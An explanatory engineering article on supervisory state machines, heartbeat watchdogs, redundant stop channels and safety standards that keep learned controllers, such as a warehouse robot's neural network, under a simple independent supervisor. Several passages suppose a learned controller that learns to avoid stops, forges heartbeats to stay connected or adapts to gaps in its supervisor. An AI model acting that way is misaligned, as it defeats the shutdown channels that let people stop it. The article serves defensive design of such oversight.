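# Supervisory state machines and independent shutdown channels for learned AI controllers

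## The controller, the supervisor, the safe state and the override path

A supervisory state machine is a small, fixed mechanism that monitors a controlled system and can force it into a safe state, whatever the main controller is doing. An independent shutdown channel lets a person or a separate device trigger that mechanism without relying on the controller. Engineers have long built such safeguards around human drivers and hand-written control programs.

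Learned controllers, such as a neural network that drives a vehicle or a language model that issues commands to software or machinery, are a newer addition to this arrangement. Their behaviour comes from training, so nobody wrote down the rule that turns, for example, a camera image into a steering command. A simple supervisor is appealing because, if it works, the system's safety no longer depends on understanding the network. But it is unclear whether the supervisor will work when the controller's actions can affect it.

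### A warehouse robot with four states

The example here is a mobile robot that carries shelves around a warehouse. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors at the US workplace-safety agency, describes industrial mobile robots as driverless machines that navigate by themselves to automate transport. One hazard it lists is that the robot could drive into a worker. The robot's learned controller is a neural network that receives the camera images and the delivery order and outputs a speed and a steering angle ten times a second.

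The controller's commands pass through the supervisor, a separate small computer with no trained parts, which determines whether they reach the motors. The supervisor has its own laser scanner, which detects anything inside a wide outer zone or a narrow inner zone around the robot, and its own wheel sensor, which detects when the robot is at a standstill. Commercial robots carry similar equipment. ABB fits its mobile robots with emergency stop buttons, a safety PLC (a programmable logic controller, the small, rugged computer used in factory automation, in a version built for safety functions) and laser scanners whose zones change with the vehicle's speed and load.

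A state machine is always in exactly one of a finite set of states, and it changes state only on listed events. This supervisor has four states. In *operate*, it passes on the network's commands unchanged. In *slow*, it passes on the steering commands but caps the speed. In *stopping*, it discards the network's commands and applies the brakes. In *stopped*, the brakes stay on and the motors have no power.

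| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| operate | something enters the outer zone | slow |
| slow | the outer zone is clear again | operate |
| operate or slow | something enters the inner zone | stopping |
| operate or slow | someone presses an emergency stop button | stopping |
| operate or slow | the network's computer is silent for half a second | stopping |
| operate or slow | the operator's station is silent for half a second | stopping |
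| stopping | the wheels stand still | stopped |
| stopped | a person presses reset, and no cause for stopping remains | slow |

If two events coincide, the one that leads to *stopping* takes priority.

In this table, a move into *stopping* is called a trip, and a trip with no hazard present is a spurious trip. The two silence rows depend on heartbeats, which are messages that the network's computer and the operator's station send at regular intervals. A missing heartbeat counts as a fault. The supervisor detects it with a watchdog timer, a countdown that restarts with each heartbeat and causes a trip if it runs out. With a half-second countdown, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres before the trip begins.

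An override path lets a person or an independent device take control away or shut the system down. This robot has two. One runs from the red button on the chassis through a wire to the supervisor and on to the motor power switch. The other is the radio link. The stop button at the operator's station ends the heartbeat, so the supervisor cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a dead radio and responds to both in the same way.

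The last row of the table contains the latch, the rule that a tripped system stays in the safe state until someone deliberately resets it. Real robots latch only some stops. On Omron's LD robots, a person must press the ON button after an emergency stop, but motor power returns automatically two seconds after a stop caused by the laser scanner. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes the same two-second wait, after which the robot checks for room to manoeuvre, plans a way around the obstacle and drives on.

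Standards have also differed on whether a person must restart a machine after a safety stop. The International Federation of Robotics' *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* describes the conflict at a time when a committee was still drafting a common standard for mobile robots. The US standard for industrial robots required a human restart from outside the robot's cell, except in collaborative applications, to confirm that the worker had left the danger area. The standard for automated guided vehicles let the vehicle continue once the obstacle was gone. Both rules make sense for the machines they were written for. Requiring a manual reset after every trip would be tiresome in an aisle that people cross all day, and staff tend to bypass safety functions they find tiresome.

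### Systems that may stop and systems that must keep working

The robot's safe state is *stopped*. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". For a supervisor, the definition should also require that the system can remain in that state. The safe state is a state of the robot and its surroundings, so a supervisor may have correctly entered *stopped* while the robot is still unsafe, for example because it is rolling backwards down a ramp on worn brakes.

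After a fault, a fail-safe system may stop performing its function, while a fail-operational system must continue. Stolte and colleagues found that writers on automated driving used these terms loosely, often without defining them, and proposed a test. For a combination of faults *f*, let *o(f)* be 1 if the system stays safe and still performs its function, 0 if it stays safe by ceasing to perform it, and −1 otherwise. A value of 0 means the system is fail-safe, and −1 means it is fail-unsafe. If the value is 1, the system is fail-operational when it still delivers at least its nominal performance and fail-degraded when it delivers less.

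The useful part of this scheme is the *f*. Each label applies to a system together with a particular set of faults, so it makes little sense to call a robot "fail-safe" without naming the faults. The warehouse robot is fail-safe for a dead radio but may well be fail-unsafe for a dead radio combined with worn brakes on a ramp.

The labels also depend on whether they describe a component or the whole system. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors on one steering rack. Motor A is fail-safe because it applies no torque when it has a fault. If motor B alone can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only enough to steer safely at reduced performance, the steering is fail-degraded. Shutting down a part is therefore acceptable only when something else can take over its function.

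The warehouse robot's supervisor only needs to cut the power. An aircraft in flight has no stopped state, so its supervisor needs a backup controller that can take over when the learned controller loses control. The backup must be simple enough for engineers to verify.

### Why engineers can check a small supervisor completely

The supervisor in the table has seven yes-or-no inputs: outer zone occupied, inner zone occupied, button pressed, network silent, operator's station silent, wheels still, and reset pressed. That gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations in each of four states, or 512 cases. A computer can go through them all almost instantly, and a patient engineer could do it on paper.

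The exercise is useful even for a system this small. If the wheel sensor fails during braking, the robot stays in *stopping* indefinitely with its brakes on, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. If someone tapes down the reset button, however, the supervisor leaves *stopped* as soon as the cause of the trip disappears, so the trip no longer latches. Accepting only a new press of the button fixes this, but the supervisor must then store one extra bit, which doubles the list to 1,024 cases.

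The network cannot be checked this way. A single grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ values, a number with nearly ten thousand digits, and images from real cameras have far more possible values. A large number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. A sorting program accepts endlessly many lists, and programmers can still prove it correct, because the program is short and regular and everyone agrees on what "sorted" means. Mathematical tools can also prove narrow properties of some neural networks without listing inputs. The deeper difficulty is probably that nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, which images contain a person, so there is no complete statement of correct behaviour to check the network against.

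The computer scientist Lui Sha built an approach around this difference. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) measures the logical complexity of software by the number of states that somebody has to check, and illustrates the approach with sorting. Suppose that engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast, complicated one. They run the fast program in its own virtual machine and let it rearrange the list only through a verified component that prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items. A quick pass then checks whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a human could do the fast program's job.

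Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is right. Sha's supervisor therefore checks where a command could lead, rejecting any that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable and allowing the rest. For the warehouse robot, the corresponding quantity is stopping distance. With a braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot needs about 1.4 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and about 10 centimetres from 0.3 metres per second. The inner zone must be at least as deep as the stopping distance, and the *slow* state exists to make this requirement easy to meet.

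The 512 cases establish only that the supervisor's logic responds correctly to its inputs. Those inputs can miss hazards. For example, a laser scanner that sweeps a plane at ankle height cannot detect a ladder sticking out at head height.

### From the dead man's handle to Simplex

The oldest relative of the heartbeat is the dead man's switch, a handle or pedal that a tram or train driver must keep pressed, and whose release cuts the power and applies the brakes. It spread in the early twentieth century, when electric trams and urban trains began to run with a driver alone at the controls. A driver who collapses onto the pedal keeps it pressed, so later trains also sound a signal at intervals and brake if the driver doesn't respond. The watchdog timer applies the same idea to a computer, which must restart the timer regularly to show that it is still running. Sha's Simplex architecture added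 a simple controller that stands by to take over. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to replace control software in a running factory without risking the factory. In a demonstration, audience members inserted bugs of their choice into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and Sha and his colleagues report that control never got worse. Sha published the idea in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation generalised it to a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the long-proven control laws of the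 747, can handle.

### Error, lost link and interference

The warehouse robot can fail in three ways that need different remedies. The failures are easy to confuse because each may end with the robot not stopping for a person.

In a *controller error*, the network might classify a worker in a dark coat as shadow and drive on. Its computer is working normally and sends heartbeats on time, so the watchdog timer doesn't detect the error. A supervisor can help if it acts on a separate source of information about the danger, here the laser scanner.

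A link failure can keep the operator's stop command from reaching the robot, for example when a steel rack blocks the radio signal. The robot should trip whenever it loses the signal, however good the network is. A second radio could make these trips less frequent.

In *interference*, the controller's own actions prevent the stop. Suppose the designer saved money by connecting the radio to the network's computer, which relays the operator's heartbeats to the supervisor. If a software fault makes that computer repeat the last message forever, the robot will stay in *operate* after the operator has gone. Or if the network and the supervisor share a processor, the network could take up all the computing time, and the supervisor would brake too late. Neither case requires anything like intent from the controller. The problem would be worse if the controller had learned in training that stops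 reduce its reward, because its errors would no longer be random with respect to the stop.

The remedy for interference is separation, which the literature on Simplex explicitly requires. Sha's guarantees assume that faults in the unverified part cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between the two. The 1995 design routes an application's communication with the rest of the system through a safety unit, which is necessary for that unit to lock the application in a safe state. The design can also give the safety unit priority on the processor. Sha and colleagues make a stronger claim about a version with three computers that monitor one another. They claim that even a malicious user with full administrative rights on one computer cannot degrade the control. This holds as long as the trouble stays on that computer, which would have to be shown for a learned controller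 with network access.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

Does the system reach its safe state without anyone having to act when a signal, the power or a program disappears? And can the controlled system block a shutdown by any action open to it? The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) lists two related criteria for reactors. The protection system must fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state on disconnection or loss of energy, and it must be separate enough from the control system to remain intact when any single control component fails. The separation criterion deals with components that break, but for learned controllers the greater worry is a controller that keeps working and interferes with the shutdown by doing so.

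Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions, and they differ in strength. Engineering rules and reliability calculations deal mainly with silence and rest on assumptions about how parts fail. Operating practice with drones, spacecraft and other machines that cannot just halt shows what designers choose as a safe state when stopping is not an option. Proofs, including some about blocked shutdowns, can cover every case within a model but give no assurance where the model is wrong. Tests in simulators, plants and aircraft put real learned controllers under a supervisor, but only in situations the testers thought to try. Accident reports record what happened to stop channels in service, but they are a poor guide to how often those channels work, because a successful stop seldom leads to an investigation. For software agents, which have no brakes or motor power to cut, most of the material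 consists of design proposals, incident counts and laws.

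## How engineering rules turn a lost signal into a stop

An engineer can make a lost signal stop a machine by designing the machine to run only while it receives a continuous supply of something, such as air pressure, electric current or messages. If the supply ends for any reason, the machine stops without anyone having to notice the fault first.

### Brakes, control rods and relays

In early train air brakes, the driver let compressed air into a pipe to push each car's brake shoes against the wheels, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse, who patented his alternative in 1869, put a reservoir of compressed air on every car and used full pressure in the pipe to keep the brakes off. When the pressure falls, a valve on each car feeds air from the car's reservoir into its brake cylinder. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose lets it out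 faster. On a long train, the pressure drop would reach the rear late and weakened, so a valve that detects a fast drop also vents the pipe at its own car, which passes the drop along. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the duty of US interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes back to 1893.

The brake still needs energy to stop the train. Westinghouse stored that energy on each car, so a burst hose cannot remove it, but it can run out in other ways. A driver who applies and releases the brakes several times in quick succession drains the reservoirs, and on a downhill stretch the train may run away. On a long train, the reservoirs can take eight to ten minutes to refill. The brake is also not fail-safe for every leak. Its emergency function depends on how fast the pressure falls, so a slow leak can empty the pipe without triggering it, as happened before the runaway at Lac-Mégantic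 in Quebec.

Reactor designers can often use gravity, which doesn't run out, to shut a reactor down. In Westinghouse reactors, magnetic drives hold the control rods above the core as long as the drives have current. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes two parallel sets of trip logic, each with its own circuit breaker. Opening either breaker cuts power to the drives, so the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

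In Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the rods also drop when they lose their holding power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a main and a secondary source for that power, and a trip must interrupt both. The second source prevents a needless shutdown when the first one fails, but it gives the trip system one more thing to disconnect. The same applies to a robot with a backup battery. General Electric's boiling-water reactors cannot use gravity because their rods enter from below. Idaho National Laboratory describes how their valves open when they lose their air supply and let water under stored pressure push the rods up. Loss of air starts this shutdown, but finishing it requires a charged accumulator, much as a train's air brakes need a full reservoir.

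Factories apply the principle with relays. A relay is a switch that stays closed only while current flows through a coil, so a cut wire opens it and the machine loses power. After many operations, the metal contacts can weld together, and cutting the coil current then no longer opens the switch. A safety relay therefore puts two contacts in series, each with its own coil and input wire, so that one welded contact cannot keep the machine running. A rigid mechanical link also connects each main contact to an auxiliary one. A welded main contact holds its auxiliary contact in the wrong position, which blocks the next start.

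A short circuit is harder to deal with than a cut wire because it supplies a voltage where there should be none. A typical light curtain, a row of light beams in front of a machine, sends 24 volts along each of two wires while the beams are clear and 0 volts when something interrupts them. If one wire touches another 24-volt line, its voltage stays on even when a person's arm is in the machine. To detect this, the device briefly drops each output to zero at least several times a second, at different moments on the two wires, and checks that the voltage falls. If it doesn't fall, or if both wires drop together, there is a short circuit and the machine stops. The drops are too brief for the relay to respond to.

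Two contacts in series work like a logical AND. If the motor current has to pass through one contact that follows the learned controller's commands and another that the supervisor holds closed, the controller can stop the robot by itself, but it can keep the robot moving only while the supervisor's contact stays closed. This gives a designer most of what they want, as long as current cannot reach the motors by another route and standing still is safe.

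### Heartbeats over an untrusted network

A radio link cannot carry a holding current, so a stream of messages takes its place. Messages from the operator's station to the supervisor may pass through access points, switches and computers that were not designed for safety. These can lose, corrupt, repeat, delay, reorder or misdirect messages. The usual remedy is to leave the network unchanged and do all the checking at the two ends. The sender adds to each heartbeat a sequence number, the identities of sender and receiver, and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards any message with a wrong checksum, a wrong address or an old sequence number, so that only a valid message restarts the timer.

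Engineers call this a black channel, and it is useful because nothing between the two ends needs a safety certificate. Whatever the network does to a heartbeat, the receiver gets either a valid message or, in effect, none. If it goes too long without a valid message, the timer runs out. The exception is a corrupted message whose checksum happens to match. With a 32-bit checksum, about one in 4.3 billion randomly scrambled messages would pass.

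Sequence numbers also solve one problem from the warehouse example, the relay computer that repeats the operator's last heartbeat forever, but they don't solve the problem of a growing delay. Suppose the operator's station sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, while the relay stores them and passes one on every 200. They arrive in order, with correct checksums and well within a 300-millisecond timeout, but after ten minutes the supervisor is receiving heartbeats that are five minutes old. If the operator presses stop then, the robot carries on for another ten minutes while the queue empties. The supervisor can prevent this by sending a fresh random number each time and accepting only a reply that returns the number within the timeout.

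A checksum protects only against accidents, since any program that can write to the network can calculate a correct one. A software agent with a general instruction to keep the robot connected might generate acceptable heartbeats to repair the connection, without taking the operator into account. Cryptographic authentication prevents this by requiring a secret key to produce a valid reply. The network between the two ends then does not need to be trusted. The learned controller may even carry the messages, because the robot stops if it delays or deletes them. But whoever installs the controller must keep it off the computers at both ends and make sure it cannot read the key.

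A valid heartbeat is also weak evidence that the sender is working. On Linux, a small background program may restart the watchdog timer at regular intervals without testing anything, so a computer whose main program has hung can still seem to be running normally. Better designs restart the timer only after the computer passes a set of self-tests. Some timers also treat a restart that comes too early as a fault, which can catch a program stuck in a loop that includes the restart command.

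### How long to wait

For example, a robot might move at 2 metres per second, with a supervisor that trips after 300 milliseconds without a valid heartbeat, a relay that takes 50 milliseconds to open, and brakes that slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared. The robot covers 0.7 metres in the 0.35 seconds before braking starts. The braking distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*), which is 4/4 = 1.0 metre. If the link fails just after a heartbeat, the robot therefore travels 1.7 metres before stopping. If the link fails just before the next heartbeat is due, the distance is 20 centimetres shorter because 100 milliseconds of the timeout have already passed.

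A shorter timeout would reduce the distance but cause more spurious trips. Suppose the operator's station sends ten heartbeats a second and the network loses 1% of them, independently. With a timeout of 300 milliseconds, three misses in a row cause a trip. A run of three misses starts when one message arrives and the next three do not, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01³. That is about one in 1.01 million messages, or one spurious trip about every 28 hours. The table below shows the same calculation for other timeouts.

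| Misses in a row before a trip | Timeout | Distance after the last heartbeat | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 1.3 m | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 200 ms | 1.5 m | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 300 ms | 1.7 m | 28 hours |
| 4 | 400 ms | 1.9 m | 117 days |
| 5 | 500 ms | 2.1 m | 32 years |

Each further miss that the supervisor tolerates adds 20 centimetres to the robot's travel, but it makes spurious trips a hundred times rarer only if messages are lost independently. Radio losses come in bursts, because a steel rack or another transmitter usually blocks several messages in succession. Suppose the network still loses 1% of all messages, but after one loss the next message is also lost half the time. A burst then begins once in 200 messages, and a quarter of the bursts last for three messages or more, so the robot trips every 80 seconds instead of every 28 hours. Each further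 miss now only doubles that interval. To get back above 28 hours, the supervisor would have to wait for fourteen misses, and the robot would travel 3.9 metres.

For the same reason, sending heartbeats more often helps less than it would if losses were independent. At twenty a second, the 300 milliseconds contain six heartbeats, and independent losses would cause a spurious trip about once in 1,600 years. But a rack that blocks the signal for half a second blocks all six. A second radio on another frequency may help if the rack doesn't block both. Driving more slowly also helps. At 1 metre per second, the same robot could wait a full second for a heartbeat and still stop within 1.3 metres, so a supervisor might cap the speed after a few misses and stop the robot only if the silence lasts.

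Designers need to limit spurious trips, which tempt staff to bypass the supervisor and can themselves do harm. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button unnecessarily can injure riders.

### What a second channel is worth

The timing calculation assumes that the relay opens. The faults that matter most here are dangerous undetected failures, which would prevent a trip and stay hidden until somebody tests the channel or needs it. If they occur at a rate λ of one per million hours and a technician tests the channel once a year (every *T* = 8,760 hours), the probability that the channel has failed grows roughly as λ*t*, from zero right after a test to 0.0088 just before the next. The average over the year is λ*T*/2, or about 0.0044, so the channel would fail to respond to about one demand in 230.

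With a second channel, either channel can stop the machine. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the year, or about 0.00003. That is 170 times lower than with one channel. But some causes disable both channels together, such as a flood in the cabinet, a faulty batch of relays or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. If 5% of failures have such a shared cause, they contribute 0.05 × λ*T*/2 = 0.00022, and the remaining independent failures add 0.00002. The total is 0.00024, only 18 times lower than with one channel.

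| Arrangement | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Two channels, either can stop | 0.00003 | 0.00024 |
| Three channels, any one can stop | 0.0000002 | 0.00022 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.00008 | 0.00029 |

Full independence would make the pair about nine times less likely to fail on demand, and adding more copies of the same channel cannot make up for its absence. A third channel only reduces the probability of failure from 0.00024 to 0.00022. Cutting the shared fraction of failures from 5% to 1% lowers the pair's probability to about 0.00007, which suggests spending the money on a different kind of relay, a separate power supply or another technician instead of a third channel. More frequent testing also helps. A single channel tested every month fails on demand with a probability of 0.00037, not much worse than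 two channels tested once a year. The test pulses of a light curtain shorten *T* from a year to a fraction of a second for the faults they can detect.

The last row shows the usual way to reduce spurious trips, which is to require two out of three channels to agree before stopping the machine. When any one channel can stop it, each extra channel adds its own false alarms. Two-out-of-three voting removes most of these, and it lowers reliability only slightly once the calculation includes failures with shared causes.

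The 5% is usually a judgement. Designers tend to obtain it by scoring a design against a checklist, such as the one in part 6 of IEC 61508, because few sites have enough double failures to count. The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had two, on 22 and 25 February 1983. Both of its trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand each time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage relays, which open the breakers mechanically when they receive the trip signal. Because both breakers had the same maintenance fault, the second was in effect no backup for the first. Earlier NRC bulletins and a circular had reported closely related problems.

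The undervoltage device follows the usual principle and acts when its voltage disappears. As a remedy, the NRC required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants to automatically trip a second device in each breaker as well, the shunt trip, which goes against that principle by acting when it receives power. A shunt trip alone would be a poor design, because a dead battery would disable it, but it does not share the weakness of the worn relay. The NRC also required plants to test the two devices separately while the reactor is running, because a test that fires both together would succeed even if one of them had failed.

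### Rules for stopping, resetting and separating

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt under power and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops. The warehouse robot makes a category 1 stop because it brakes first and cuts the motor power at standstill. If the robot loses power while braking, the stop becomes category 0, so it should have spring-applied brakes that current holds open.

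ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, gives the stop function priority over all other functions in every operating mode. A learned controller therefore may not postpone a stop to finish a manoeuvre. The stop must latch, and the manual reset may only permit a restart, not cause one. On a strict reading, the warehouse robot's state table breaks the reset rule. Pressing reset leads straight to *slow*, where the network's commands reach the motors again, so the robot could drive off while the person is still standing next to it. A fifth state, in which the supervisor waits for a separate start command, would solve this. ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, because it works only if somebody presses the button.

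IEC 61508 is the general standard for such safety functions. It covers functional safety, which The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* defines as the part of overall safety that depends on the safety-related system working correctly. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). For a function called on no more than once a year, the SIL depends on the average probability of failure on demand.

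| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

By failure probability alone, the single channel above reaches SIL 2. The pair reaches SIL 4 if its failures are independent and SIL 3 if 5% of them share a cause. But a warehouse robot probably triggers its shutdown several times a day, and for such frequent demands the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. On that scale, a single channel with one dangerous failure per million hours reaches SIL 1. Besides these numerical targets, the standard limits which architectures qualify for each level and prescribes a development process meant to prevent design errors.

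IEC 61508 also says that designers may not assume the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless that system itself meets the standard. Designers would need evidence to claim even that rate for a neural network operating among people.

IEC 61511 applies these ideas to process plants. Its separation rule allows for a learned controller, because a plant need not qualify its ordinary control system if that system is separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. If a sensor's failure would both upset the process and disable the response to the upset, the two systems may share that sensor only if an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the reason to give the warehouse robot's supervisor its own laser scanner instead of letting it reuse the network's cameras. IEC (2026) sells the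 standard in a pack labelled "IEC 61511:2026", but the parts in the pack date from 2016 to 2020, so the label does not indicate a new edition.

Some designers will want to run the supervisor and the network on the same computer. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508's software part has an annex with non-binding guidance on techniques for preventing interference between programs that share a computer. Its topics include independence in space and in time (IEC, 2025). In practice, this means one program must not be able to overwrite another's memory or use up its processor time.

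The second edition of IEC 61508, issued in April 2010, is still the published one (IEC, 2010). Voting on the third is scheduled to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new hardware part will contain requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions, according to IEC's list of changes (IEC, 2026).

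### Where the standards place a learned component

The aviation standard practice ASTM F3269 is essentially Sha's Simplex architecture. Its 2021 edition covers aircraft with functions too complex for developers to verify in the usual way. Developers must verify the safety monitor, the switch and the simpler recovery function to a level that matches the hazard, but they may verify the complex function to a lower level. As with the robot, the monitor must act early enough to allow for its own delay and the time the recovery takes.

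The main document for AI in general is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A supervisor overseeing a learned controller is the third case. The contents list from Standards Australia includes a clause on detection mechanisms for switching, which roughly corresponds to handing over to a backup controller. Another clause covers a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, which roughly corresponds to capping the robot's speed.

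The report sorts AI in two ways, by technology class and by usage level. Developers can build and review class I technology with existing techniques, class II only partly, and class III not at all. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a system that predicts how hydrogen will spread and helps operators understand the danger better. The designers place the AI at usage level D, outside the safety function, because an independent emergency shutdown with a conventional logic solver performs that function. This lets them rely on existing risk-reduction measures and update the model while the system is in use.

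Their reasoning only partly applies to a learned controller. The hydrogen model informs people, whereas a robot's controller creates the situations in which the supervisor has to act. TR 5469 has a separate level, C, for AI that can affect a safety function indirectly. Level C seems to fit a learned controller better, unless the designer can show that the controller has no influence on the supervisor.

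A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards body, gives the first part of TS 22440 nearly the same scope as TR 5469, including non-AI safety functions for systems that use AI. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, a set of application examples, on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still listed the specification as under development in October. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, lists a related specification that was published in 2024, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. TS 8200 covers, among other things, how control passes from the system to someone else.

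The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to the same classes. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft scope the British standards body published for comment, applies to class I software, and to class II in combination with TS 22440. It mentions class III software only to note that integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. If the final text keeps this wording, a neural network that nobody can review with existing techniques will have no way to qualify for use in a safety function under the standard. The network could still drive the robot, with a conventional supervisor between it and the motors.

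### What certificates and calculated rates leave open

The failure rates in these calculations are mostly predictions. Borres (2026), in *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs*, works through the example of an Analog Devices voltage regulator that supplies a safety controller. A prediction method gives the part 7.15 failures per billion hours, which Borres divides among failure modes. In 29% of failures the output drops to about zero, which is safe because the system then stops. Most of the dangerous failures produce too high a voltage, and Borres assumes a protective circuit that catches 60% of these, the most that IEC 61508 allows a designer to claim for that technique. With this circuit, the predicted rate of dangerous undetected failures falls from 3.3 to 1.7 per billion hours. The method is reasonable for comparing designs, but it doesn't require any observed failures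 of this regulator.

Such rates also don't cover design mistakes, such as mounting the laser scanner too low. The development process in IEC 61508 should catch some of these mistakes, and a certificate is evidence that an assessor checked whether the developers followed it. According to the foreword of IEC (2025), independent bodies, not the IEC, handle certification, and IEC publications express, as nearly as possible, an international consensus of opinion. That consensus draws on a great deal of experience with relays and valves but very little with learned controllers.

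The standards provide for component failures and refer to attacks by outsiders. A learned controller that forges heartbeats to keep the robot connected is neither a failed component nor an outsider, so the standards fit this kind of interference poorly. The draft scope from BSI requires designers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in their hazard analysis but leaves the precautions to separate security standards.

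The reliability arithmetic also assumes that the controller's dangerous errors are independent of outages in the protection, which matters more for a learned controller than for a valve. A probability of 0.00024 means that the pair of channels is out of action for about two hours a year. If the controller makes one dangerous error a year at a random moment, error and outage would coincide about once in 4,100 years. But if the network has learned in training that it completes deliveries faster whenever nothing caps its speed near people, its dangerous errors would cluster in those two hours, and multiplying the error rate by the outage probability would greatly underestimate the risk. IEC 61511 requires designers to look for common causes of failure between the control system and the protection. They usually consider shared sensors and power supplies, and could easily overlook a controller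 that has adapted to its supervisor's absence.

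## Deployed systems in which stopping at once is not safe

The warehouse robot can respond to every fault by braking and cutting its power, because it then stays where it is. A drone that loses motor power falls, and a chemical reactor can boil over after its stirrer and cooling pumps stop. Designers of such systems have to decide what the system should do instead of switching off, how long it should wait first, and who may return it to normal operation.

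### How a drone responds to a silent radio

PX4 is an open-source autopilot, the software that keeps a drone stable and on course. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a response to a lost link in several stages. The drone first keeps following the last position of the operator's control sticks until a timeout expires, so this timeout has to be short. *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, a settings list from the US drone manufacturer Skydio, gives a timeout of 0.5 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time.

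The drone then enters *Hold*, in which a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles. A second timer, which the operator sets before the flight, gives the radio time to reconnect and the operator time to notice the problem. Moving the sticks has no effect during this time, so the operator has to select a different flight mode to take over. If the timer runs out first, the drone carries out an action the operator chose in advance.

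| Action | What the drone does | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | hovers or circles | a position estimate |
| Return | flies back to its home position | its global position and a stored home position |
| Land | lands where it is | a local position estimate |
| Descend | comes down without controlling where | no position estimate |
| Terminate | turns off all controllers and sets its outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute | none |

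*Descend* is a fallback for a drone that has lost its position. Without manual control, PX4 first attempts *Return*, then *Land*, and uses *Descend* only if it has no position estimate. Each step needs less information than the one before and gives less control over where the drone ends up.

If two faults trigger different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. Suppose the operator has assigned *Return* to loss of the control-stick signal and *Land* to loss of the ground station link. If both are lost, the drone lands where it is. That is probably right over a field, but returning would be better over a lake, and PX4's ranking of actions does not account for what is below the drone.

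How the drone recovers depends on which stage of the failsafe response it has reached. If a satellite-navigation fault clears during *Hold*, the drone resumes its mission, but once *Return* or *Land* has begun, the drone continues that manoeuvre even if the fault clears. This partial latch prevents the drone from switching back and forth when a fault is intermittent. In most cases the operator can still take over by changing the flight mode. After termination, someone has to restart the autopilot on the ground.

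PX4 has separate timeouts for the control sticks, the ground station and an "offboard" computer that sends flight commands. A learned controller would probably use the offboard connection. If its messages stop, PX4 switches to a preselected flight mode after a set delay. Like the warehouse robot's watchdog timer, this timeout detects missing messages but not a wrong command that arrives on time. Operators can also make PX4 ignore a lost link in particular modes, so that a drone surveying a field can finish its stored flight plan. Skydio sets *Return* as the default response to a lost data link.

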